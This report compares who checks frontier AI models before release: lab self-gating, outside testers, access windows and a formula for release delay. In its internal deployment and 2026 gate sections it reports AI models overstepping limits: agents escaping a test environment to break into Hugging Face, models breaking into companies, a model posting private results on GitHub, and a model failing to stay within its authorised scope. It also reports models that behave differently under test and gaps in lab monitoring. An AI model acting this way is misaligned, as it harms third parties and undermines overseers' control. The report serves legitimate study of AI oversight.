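# Who checks a frontier AI model before release: self-gating, cross-lab review, standards bodies, pause verification and checkpoint sharing compared

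## What a pre-release check is and how its delay is measured

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. The companies that build these models are called labs, and the best known in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. A pre-release check is an examination of a frontier model before the public can use it, and it may change whether, when or in what form the lab releases the model. The check can be done by the lab's own staff, a hired specialist, a competitor or a government institute.

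Most of these checks look for abilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, lists several in *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an undated report with examples from early 2025. They include help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, automated cyberattacks, and autonomous AI research. Some labs also test whether a model deceives the people overseeing it. Several have published a safety framework, a set of rules that fixes in advance the level of dangerous capability (the capability threshold) at which the lab must strengthen its safeguards or halt.

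### From training to the public

To train a model, a lab uses large clusters of chips to adjust its weights, the numbers that determine what it does. The model trains first on a huge body of text and other data, then in further rounds that teach it to follow instructions, use tools and refuse some requests. Along the way, the lab saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, which testers can load and query much as they would a finished model.

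A reviewer could get involved before training begins, when there is no model to test yet. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) lists what a lab could tell governments or trusted partners at that point, including the expected start and end dates, the computing power, the expected capability level, and which evaluators will have how many weeks. A testing institute that knows when training will end can keep staff free for that date, and Belfield thinks this might speed up the evaluation. All of this information is a forecast, though, and training runs sometimes turn out differently than expected.

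During training, labs can run quick automated tests on checkpoints. If the scores rise well above the trend from earlier models, the lab may start deeper testing or tighten security while training continues. But a checkpoint is a poor substitute for the final model, because later training changes what the model can do. Some developers are trying to test a late checkpoint and then use automated metrics to confirm that later changes stayed within bounds, but the Frontier Model Forum says these techniques are not yet reliable.

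The next stage is internal deployment, in which the lab's own staff and systems use the model, often long before the public hears of it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) puts this period at weeks or months. OpenAI reported six months of safety research, risk assessment and iteration before it released GPT-4 in 2023, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025, revised 2026) lists Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among the models that labs appear to have used internally before release.

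Researchers disagree about what "internal deployment" should cover. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) defines it as deployment in which only the developing organisation has access to the model. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) rejects such definitions and would count any model that does privileged work inside a lab, such as AI research or maintaining core infrastructure, even if the public can also use it. The first definition is more useful for measuring the timing of checks, because it identifies the period when only the lab has the model.

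A check that waits for the public release misses that stretch, and the stretch carries risks of its own. Labs often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points out that an internal research system might also run code on company servers, as an outside chatbot cannot. Misuse by people with few resources mostly requires wide access. Autonomous action, deception and the theft of weights by a capable adversary do not. Lawmakers have noticed: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI all call for plans and reports on the risks of internal use. OpenAI has put a gate of its own at this point. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship of September 2026, describes a "blocking" alignment evaluation, a test of whether the model behaves as its developers intend,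 which comes before internal use. (A system card is the report that a lab publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards.)

Some models may never be released. Of the 20 interview participants in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* who gave a clear answer on this, half expected labs to keep models capable of AI research internal, and 20% expected a public release. One participant predicted that labs would hold back the large model and sell cheaper ones trained on its outputs (distillation). The sample is small, and these are only expectations. But if labs do keep such models internal, a check tied to release would not cover the most capable model in existence.

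When the lab settles on the checkpoint it intends to release, together with its safeguards, it has a release candidate. Now a reviewer can examine what the public will actually get. How long that takes depends on how deep the testing goes, and the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three depths:

- A relative assessment compares the new model's benchmark scores with those of a model already judged safe enough. It takes days.
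- A bottleneck assessment tests for a specific skill that experts think stands between a would-be attacker and serious harm, such as troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. For a model near a threshold it takes from a few days to a couple of weeks after the testers receive the candidate, and longer if something worrying turns up.
- A threat simulation plays through a large part of an attack with harmless stand-ins, for instance by giving novices a series of laboratory tasks with and without the model's help. The Forum gives no duration, but calls such studies extremely resource-intensive and suggests that labs may do better to run them periodically than for each release.

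These figures are for the labs' own teams, who already have access, computing power and colleagues nearby. They also predate models like Astra. An outside reviewer starting without those advantages in late 2026 would probably need longer.

The last step before general release is often staged access, in which a few chosen users get the model first. GPT-6 Astra went to a limited set of organisations on 3 September 2026, with paying ChatGPT customers and software developers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Its most advanced cybersecurity features were to stay with a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Testing can continue during this stage, and a lab that serves the model from its own computers can still change or withdraw it.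 Being able to do so helps against harms that build up gradually but does little against a sudden one. For some models, this is also the final stage. Anthropic sells Claude Mythos 5.2 only to organisations that pass its verification or buy its enterprise security product, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

### Four questions to ask of any check

Pre-release checks differ in who reviews the model, when the review happens, what it produces, and its release latency, the number of days it delays the release. The choice of reviewer determines how independent the judgement is, and usually how much the reviewer can see. A reviewer needs an access window, a period in which to use the model before its release. Reviewing a checkpoint answers different questions from reviewing the release candidate.

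People tend to run different outputs together under words like "testing" or "approval", so it is worth keeping them apart.

| Output | What it consists of | Power over the release |
|---|---|---|
| Test findings | Scores, transcripts and weaknesses, which the reviewer passes to the lab | None, unless the lab acts on them |
| Published report | An account that anyone can read, such as a system card | Indirect, through customers, the press and regulators |
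| Recommendation | The reviewer's judgement that the lab should release, wait or add safeguards | The lab can decline it |
| Binding decision | A yes or no from someone with authority over the release | A no holds the model back |
| Proof that a rule was kept | Evidence about the lab's conduct, for example that it stopped a certain kind of training | None by itself; it says little about what the model can do |

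One check can produce several of these. The Frontier Model Forum says that in most labs one team develops the model and a separate team assesses it, and that labs may also name a decision-maker who has the authority to make the go/no-go decision and is formally responsible for the remaining risk. In that arrangement, the assessors produce findings and perhaps a recommendation, and only the decision-maker gives a binding answer. An outside tester whose findings go to the same decision-maker adds information but no second power to block the release.

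### Counting the days

Suppose the lab hands over the release candidate on day 0 and had planned to release it on day S. The review takes R days, and fixing what it finds takes another F days. The lab can release on day S or on day R + F, whichever comes later. The delay is therefore

**D = max(0, R + F − S)**

This measure of delay is a bookkeeping device for comparing mechanisms and does not come from the literature. It is mainly used to separate the length of a review from the delay it adds. A lab already needs some days between settling on a candidate and launching it, to run its own tests, write the system card and prepare servers, and a review can run during those days without delaying the launch. For example, a 30-day review that finds nothing to fix adds no delay if it starts 30 days before the planned release, but adds 20 days if it starts 10 days before.

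S is hard to measure because it must be the gap the lab would have chosen without the review. Suppose a lab would have launched ten days after handover but schedules 30 because it knows a review is coming. The review has then delayed the release by 20 days, even though the published date never moves. Outsiders can seldom check what that gap would have been, because labs guard their release plans. Belfield notes that competition policy sometimes treats release dates as commercially sensitive, and that labs may fear rivals will change their own launch dates in response.

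F depends on the kind of output the check produces. A lab that receives only test findings can decide that nothing needs fixing and set F to zero. A reviewer with a veto can insist on repairs and a retest, and F then runs until the reviewer is satisfied, which may never happen. If several reviewers work at the same time, the delay is the time the slowest one takes. If they work one after another, it is the sum of their times.

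The measured delay also depends on which release marks its end. For example, the US government's review window of up to 30 days ends when a model goes to "other trusted partners", according to the June 2026 order quoted in R&D World (2026). The window therefore ends at staged access rather than general release.

Astra shows how hard D is to measure for a real model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that on 7 August 2026 OpenAI said that after internal tests it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. OpenAI said it would expand safety testing and pause internal activities that fell short of stricter security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the threshold, which means that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without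 a person guiding each step. The first customers got access two days later. The release came 27 days after the warning, but this isn't the delay, because OpenAI had not announced a release date to count from. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the release had slipped by "a certain number of weeks", first because of a general pause after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and then because OpenAI needed extra time to make the launch safe. Only the extra time belongs to the check on Astra, and nobody outside OpenAI can say how many of the weeks that was.

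The formula leaves out costs that arise before there is a release candidate, so a mechanism that acts earlier can have a D of zero and still be expensive. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that stricter security in the environments where it trains and evaluates models had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

### How fast releases come

Whether a delay of 20 or 30 days is long depends on how soon the next model arrives. In June 2026, R&D World cited a tracker showing that the median gap between a leading lab's frontier releases was 49 days so far that year, down from about 170 in 2023. R&D World does not name the tracker or the lab, or say whether a small, cheap model counts as a frontier release.

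*The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026), a count with a stated method, pools flagship text and reasoning models from seven labs, two of them Chinese, into one sequence. The average gap between releases fell from 38 days in 2023 to 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in the first half of 2026. The 23 releases in those last six months come to about one per lab every 55 days, which is close enough to make the tracker's 49 plausible. The same calculation for 2023 gives well over 200 days rather than the tracker's 170, though some of the seven labs had not yet released anything for part of that year. The tracker's downward trend is probably right, but its exact values deserve little weight.

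Later counts show that the interval between releases depends heavily on what qualifies as a release. By 18 November 2026, OpenAI had released 14 models that year, Anthropic 12, Google 11 and Meta 7, according to Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), an Indian newspaper report. OpenAI's total works out to one model every 23 days, but the list includes lightweight models and counts variants released together as separate entries. Within the Astra line alone, the gap was 75 days, from GPT-6 Astra on 3 September to GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, the date TecAdmin gives.

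It is also unclear whether the pace is still rising. Segreto describes an interval that keeps roughly halving, while the investor Tunguz, in a 2026 blog post based on the model catalogue of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, finds the release rate flat since November 2025. Both can be right if most of the acceleration came before that month, but then it would be a mistake to extrapolate the halving. Tunguz also measures the time between large steps at the frontier, which is closer to what a delayed lab stands to lose. Steps of three points or more on Artificial Analysis' index of model capability came about 3.5 months apart. A 30-day delay is less than a third of that interval, compared with more than half of a 49-day gap.

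Even the shorter gap may be too long a standard for judging how a delay affects a lab's commercial position, because rivals launch so close together. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, Google released Gemini 4 Carbon the next day, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed a week after that. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Fable 5.2 took first place on the index from Gemini 4 Carbon. If a check had delayed Fable 5.2 by 30 days, it would have launched last of the three instead of first.

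## The lab decides for itself under its own safety framework

The people best placed to impose such a delay work for the lab it would hurt. Under self-gating, the lab itself decides whether to release a model, following rules it wrote. Twelve leading AI companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025, according to Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026). The best known are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

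### From threat model to system card

The three frameworks describe much the same procedure in different words. OpenAI's is the easiest to see in practice, because the company wrote publicly about applying it to GPT-6 Astra.

A lab starts from a threat model, an account of who might use its AI to cause serious harm and how. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement (AI that speeds up the development of stronger AI). If a lab leaves a danger off its list, the framework sets no threshold for it and nobody has to test for it.

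OpenAI has two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for each danger on the list. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, an ability OpenAI attributed to Astra. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Staff have to judge whether their results meet the standard of "many" systems or a "hardened" target, because neither standard is a test score.

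The tests have to bring out the best the model can do, because a model that fails with poor tools may succeed once an attacker supplies better ones. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the AI testing nonprofit METR, lists a promise not to underestimate models among the features the frameworks share, along with testing schedules, conditions for halting development, and internal and external oversight. This promise is getting harder to keep. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, cited by Vishwarupe and colleagues, found that models now distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

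Staff then compare the results with the threshold. With Astra, OpenAI acted once it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, without waiting for proof. That is the cautious way to read an ambiguous result, but it depends on staff admitting that the result is ambiguous.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model at the High level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk of severe harm. At the Critical level, it must also have sufficient safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. Both requirements depend heavily on what counts as sufficient. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the April 2025 version, objects that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

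For the internal sign-off, OpenAI staff write a Capabilities Report on whether the model has crossed a threshold and a Safeguards Report on how the protections work and how well. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from different parts of the company, reviews both reports, assesses the remaining risk and recommends to top management whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Management decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

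The lab publishes the system card last, after it has made its release decision. An outside expert who spots a flaw in the card can therefore only argue for changing or withdrawing a model that people are already using.

### The three frameworks compared

The table compares who decides and what can stop them. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026 and published another version in April, but the entries on Anthropic's signatories come from the 2025 text.

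| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | February 2026, with signatories from 2025 | April 2025 | September 2025 |
| Who signs | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Google's internal safety and compliance councils |
| What holds a model back | Inadequate safeguards, if Anthropic has a significant lead over competitors | At High, no release without sufficient safeguards; at Critical, these must also cover development | No general release at a critical capability level without an approved safety case |
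| Who can overrule | The board, through its ordinary authority | The board, which may reverse a decision | Nobody outside Google |
| If rivals go ahead without safeguards | Anthropic may continue | OpenAI may adjust its requirements | Google's adoption of the measures may depend on what others do |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind requires one when a model reaches a "critical capability level", its term for a capability threshold. In September 2025 it extended safety case reviews to large-scale internal deployment of models that reach its levels for AI research.

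Everyone who can approve a release or overrule that decision works for the company or sits on its board. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a partial exception, because its members have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. Under the 2025 text of the company's safety framework, Anthropic tells the trust about a deployment decision before going ahead, but the trust has no vote on the release.

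All three frameworks also make some allowance for competitors. *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) reported that OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. Under the clause's conditions, the company would first confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

Anthropic's change went further because its earlier promise was firmer. It had pledged to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The version of its safety framework that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped this pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

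A reasonable argument for this is that if one lab stops while equally capable rivals continue, the world gets the dangerous capability at about the same time, and the lab that cared enough to stop loses its influence over how the technology develops. But the new condition may almost never hold. In November 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all launched flagship models within nine days, and a lab in that position would struggle to claim a significant lead unless it counted unreleased models. In place of the pledge, Anthropic offers more reporting. Vishwarupe and colleagues note that the April 2026 text commits it to publishing risk reports with few redactions and giving outside reviewers a private version. This makes the company's reasoning easier to criticise but does not oblige it to stop.

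OpenAI's framework is due for replacement too. On 18 August, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to "evolve" it to cover training as well as deployment. Constantin (2026) reported this as a rewrite in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. On 28 September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves by trial and reward. The company said it was still working on a framework to codify this.

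OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists no new Preparedness Framework among its posts from 7 October to 9 November. On 18 November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which explains its current practice from training to release. The April 2025 version of the framework therefore still seems to be in force, supplemented by practices OpenAI has announced in separate posts.

OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, which it uses to comply with California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice. When launching it, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation and included practices beyond what the law required. If a promise appears only in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI can therefore probably change it without breaking the California law or the EU code.

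### What the gate did in 2026

OpenAI warned on 7 August that Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities, the day after its staff reached that conclusion. It paused some internal work on the model, began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent (a system that carries out tasks with tools), and said it would have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only High.

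By 18 August, OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, and was keeping its largest planned run on hold. It estimated that the new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as its first Critical model.

The restricted rollout began on 3 September, 27 days after the warning, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how much delay the gate caused. The gate limited who first got the model and its cyber features, but did not stop the release. The framework permits the release of a "Critical" model once the company judges its own safeguards sufficient, and the first customers got this one two days after the designation. Presumably most of the work on safeguards came earlier, in the weeks when OpenAI was already treating the model as possibly Critical.

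OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to a Wall Street Journal report of 28 September cited in Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This is the clearest case in 2026 of a lab's own gate stopping a release. The reported reason was an alignment failure rather than a new dangerous capability crossing a threshold.

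The next model in the line, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. If it replaced the shelved model, customers waited 17 to 47 days longer than planned, depending on the intended release date in October. OpenAI kept releasing other models in the meantime, so the delay affected only one product. For example, it published a system card addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October.

OpenAI never had an unconditional pledge to pause, yet it paused training and shelved a flagship model. A lab without such a pledge may therefore still stop when its staff are worried enough. But Anthropic gave up a commitment that outsiders could hold it to. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra with some extra monitoring and called the remaining risk acceptable, it would have been hard for anyone to show that it had broken its own rules.

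### The judge's commercial interest

A lab that delays a model loses sales and rank immediately, while much of the harm from releasing a dangerous one may fall on other people, perhaps only months later. The managers who accept the remaining risk on the lab's behalf are also responsible for its revenue. When the tests are ambiguous and the standard is "sufficiently minimized", even an honest manager with a launch date in mind can persuade themselves that the model meets it.

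California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, went further and sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. He blamed the attack on a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), and called it one of 80 known incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that OpenAI itself had reported these cases of lost control to his office, and that no court has yet ruled on the claims. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge every major lab had identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

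That reply is fair, but if every lab has the problem, the case for letting each lab judge itself gets weaker.

Lawsuits could in principle correct the incentive by making the lab pay for harm to others, but the fines sought in this case are small. The state asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so each defendant would owe $200,000 if the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation. The court could count them differently. The state also wants court orders and the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, which would hurt the defendants far more than the fines.

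OpenAI shelved a flagship model in 2026 despite the expense, which is evidence against the claim that a lab will always release. But clear cases like this are weak evidence of how labs decide close ones, which rarely become public. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors who will work inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes agreements that provide for access and published findings but give the assessors no say over release.

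### Internal deployment and the Hugging Face incident

Even an impartial judge of releases would have missed the worst incident of the year, because no release was pending. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cyber capabilities of some models in an environment cut off from the internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems. California alleges in its complaint that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved about 700 agents, according to IBTimes UK. The public had no access to any of the versions involved. The agents ran mainly on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the company's November document.

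A check at public release would never have covered that model. The framework's rule for the development stage would have helped little, because it applies only from the Critical rating up. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, was rated only High, and the research model was about the same size.

This is more awkward for self-gating because the accident happened during a capability test, and the rest of the procedure depends on that step. A tester who wants to see everything a model can do has good reason to switch off the safeguards that would make it refuse. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged it had "intentionally not enabled" them. Anthropic had a similar problem when its models broke into three companies during tests, running without the safety monitoring it applies to public versions. The more seriously a lab takes capability testing, the stronger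 the containment it needs, and neither lab's was good enough.

OpenAI's monitoring had a matching gap. Before the incident, the company mainly monitored internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest, and did not monitor all training and other use of models with tools. It monitored some of the right places but ranked the risks incorrectly.

Other dangers of internal use develop more slowly. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes how a model that writes a lab's research code could fudge numbers or hide inconvenient results, weakening safety work on its successors. Researchers would struggle to catch this because nobody knows the right answer in advance. A malicious employee could also misuse an unrestricted model or help someone steal its weights. The state disclosure laws set no minimum standard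 for managing these risks.

Transformer also reports that OpenAI's own oversight of internal use at least partly worked in one case. An unreleased model ignored an instruction to keep its results private and posted them publicly on GitHub. OpenAI took the model out of internal use, logged its misbehaviour, improved the safeguards and redeployed it, though no law required the company to do so. But it apparently waited at least ten weeks to tell the public, and in the meantime it celebrated the model's achievements in mathematics without mentioning the problem.

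OpenAI has since moved some of its safety checks earlier. Its November document divides a model's life into three stages, research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model enters the next stage. Before employees can use a model in their ordinary work, it must undergo tests of its alignment and of how easily staff can monitor it. According to the Japanese report, OpenAI calls internal deployment a major change in risk because the model can then access the internet, staff messages and the company's source code.

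This improves on a check at release alone, but it is still self-gating, and in some respects a weaker form of it. The Safety Advisory Group "may" examine the decisions at each stage, while outside testing comes before public release and only for the most capable models. A model that is never released could therefore pass every review without anyone outside the company testing it.

### What system cards leave out

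Outsiders mostly see this process through the system card. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares the cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a checklist of what a reader needs to know to judge a chemical or biological test. Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one card, another eight were met only in part, and seven were not met by any card. No card gave sample questions, fully described how the testers drew out the model's abilities, or stated a specific result that would have shown the lab's conclusion to be wrong.

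Such omissions can change what a reader concludes. In its card for o3, OpenAI reported that the model scored 59% on a virology troubleshooting test, the same as the older o1, which suggests no progress. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. When SecureBio, which made the test, ran the harder version it recommends, in which the model has to find all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. SecureBio published that recommendation only after OpenAI's card came out, so OpenAI was not being deceptive, but readers of the card could not have known that the easier format might be hiding a difference.

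Google DeepMind's card had a different gap, which was that it compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models and not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added the experts' scores, the model scored higher on three of the six tests and was plausibly level on the other three (on one of the six, the experts had taken a harder version). For someone worried about biological weapons, learning that a model roughly matches or beats experts is very different from learning that it beats its predecessor.

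These cards are from spring 2025, before the checklist existed, and the labs may have improved since. Reed and colleagues also chose them because they were among the most detailed available; some companies had published no card for their flagship models. Later evidence is not encouraging. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which the sector averaged 40 out of 100. They also discuss Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected users in April 2026 with a technical report, a risk assessment and independent evaluations. They consider this the most cooperative disclosure available, but found that key parts of the risk report were redacted and that outsiders could not reproduce the central safety claims. Their position paper argues for stricter rules, so it emphasises the gaps.

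Labs have some good reasons for leaving details out of what they publish. Published test questions can end up in the training data of later models and spoil the test, and a detailed account of a weapons test might help someone build the weapon. But a single sample question would do little damage, as Reed and colleagues point out, and the lab can black out the dangerous parts. For material too sensitive to publish, Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest confidential review. They think a lab that cannot show its evidence even to confidential reviewers should make a weaker claim.

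One item on the STREAM checklist, the time the lab allowed for interpreting the results before deployment, would also help measure delay. If labs routinely published that figure, outsiders would know at least part of the review time, which they now have to guess.

Even a complete card would cover only the model that the lab releases, with its safeguards on. Gioino writes that Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in September 2026 that the published evaluations may "not have been representative" of where labs had used their models.

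### The labs' reply

Labs answer these criticisms by saying that they know their models best and can act fastest. Both claims have some merit. A lab has the weights, the training data, the internal logs and the people who built the model. An outside tester has to negotiate for access to each of these, and may need weeks to learn what the lab's staff already know. Labs can also act quickly: OpenAI restricted internal work within days of its first worrying results on Astra.

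On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the company stopped the run after two and a half hours. It then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. No outside reviewer has the access or authority to stop a lab's training within hours.

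This advantage depends on the lab noticing the problem, and in the Hugging Face attack OpenAI's monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The difference between July and September suggests that OpenAI learned quickly, though the September incident was much smaller.

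Speed is also a better argument for letting the lab decide when to stop a training run, which can't wait for a committee of outsiders, than when to restart it or release the model. Those decisions take days or weeks anyway, so someone without a stake in the launch could look at the same evidence in that time.

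## Outside evaluators: contracted, embedded and licensed

Labs already show some of this evidence to outsiders, mostly contracted testers who use an unreleased model for a few days or weeks and report to the lab. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with continuing access. A bill in the US Congress would require the largest labs to hire licensed verifiers, who are government-licensed private assessors that report to officials as well as to the lab. Of the three, licensed verifiers would depend least on the lab's goodwill, though the lab would still choose which one to hire.

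### What contracted testers do

Most of the testers are specialists. METR measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, Apollo Research looks for deception, and SecureBio tests for knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. They usually work through an API, an interface that sends their prompts to the lab's servers and returns the model's answers, so the weights stay with the lab.

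OpenAI gives testers a version meant for the public by default, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). If the question requires it, testers can also get a version with fewer safeguards, some of OpenAI's own test results, and the model's reasoning trace, which is the text it writes while working through a problem before answering. For GPT-5, cybersecurity and biology testers tried the model both with and without its safeguards. If testers see only refusals, they learn little about what the model could do for someone who bypasses its safeguards.

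Some assessors review the lab's tests instead of running their own. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI tested whether an attacker could retrain it to be dangerous. Few organisations outside the big labs have the infrastructure for such an experiment, so OpenAI did the retraining itself and had outsiders examine its methods and results over several weeks. It adopted some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others. For GPT-5, OpenAI also asked biologists to try their own scenarios on a helpful-only version and score how useful its guidance would be to a novice and to an expert like themselves.

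Evaluators give the lab their test findings and sometimes recommendations, which the lab usually summarises in the system card. OpenAI says this work has shaped its deployment decisions, but none of its examples is a postponed or cancelled release.

METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from November 2025, shows how a tester can get from a short test to a judgement. METR first estimated the model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The estimate was 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. METR then checked whether this fitted the trend from earlier models, extended the trend six months ahead, and asked whether a model at that level could automate AI research or survive outside its developer's control. METR concluded that the model was a low-risk, incremental improvement.

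The range is wide, but METR partly makes up for this by judging the most capable model OpenAI might have in six months, not just the current one. This only works if the trend holds. It also depends on the lab giving METR accurate information, because API users can't see whether the lab has changed the model's architecture or how it rewards the model in training. For GPT-5, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist", and METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) credits the answers with increasing its confidence that the test results were not misleading.

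### Who pays, and who may publish

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside testers, in money or free use of its models, and says payment never depends on the result. Some testers decline payment. According to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for its evaluations but accepts access and free use of models from companies including OpenAI and Anthropic.

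Publication is more contentious. Under the contract excerpts OpenAI released with its 2025 post, testers may publish research based on their work only after OpenAI reviews the text and approves it in writing. Anything a tester produces with an unreleased model, including the model's answers, is confidential. One excerpt exempts noncommercial research on the generally available version and ends most confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets.

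Under terms like these, the findings that matter most for safety could be the hardest to publish. A tester can rerun its tests on a released model and publish the results. But if alarming findings led the lab to shelve the model, as OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests, the tester would have no public version to test. It might then have to wait two years to publish unless OpenAI agreed to an earlier date.

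OpenAI says it reviews outside evaluators' texts for confidentiality and factual accuracy. METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max begins with a notice that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. A communications team also looks after the company's reputation, so readers can't be sure that the review was limited to confidentiality and accuracy.

### How long testers get

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists how long testers had access to models before release, based on system cards and testers' reports. Miclchen used Claude to compile the list and only spot-checked it, though METR's own account confirms that it had a week with GPT-4.5. The table leaves out government institutes, and its last column roughly converts the access periods into working days.

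| Model | Tester | Documented window | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini and o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 12 days and 6 days | 8 and 5 |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work done in one week | 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | 11 to 15 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of testing, with first access four weeks before release | 15 to 20 |
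| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Apollo Research | Less than a week | 5 at most |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | Less than the 12 days between first access and launch | 8 at most |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | 6 |

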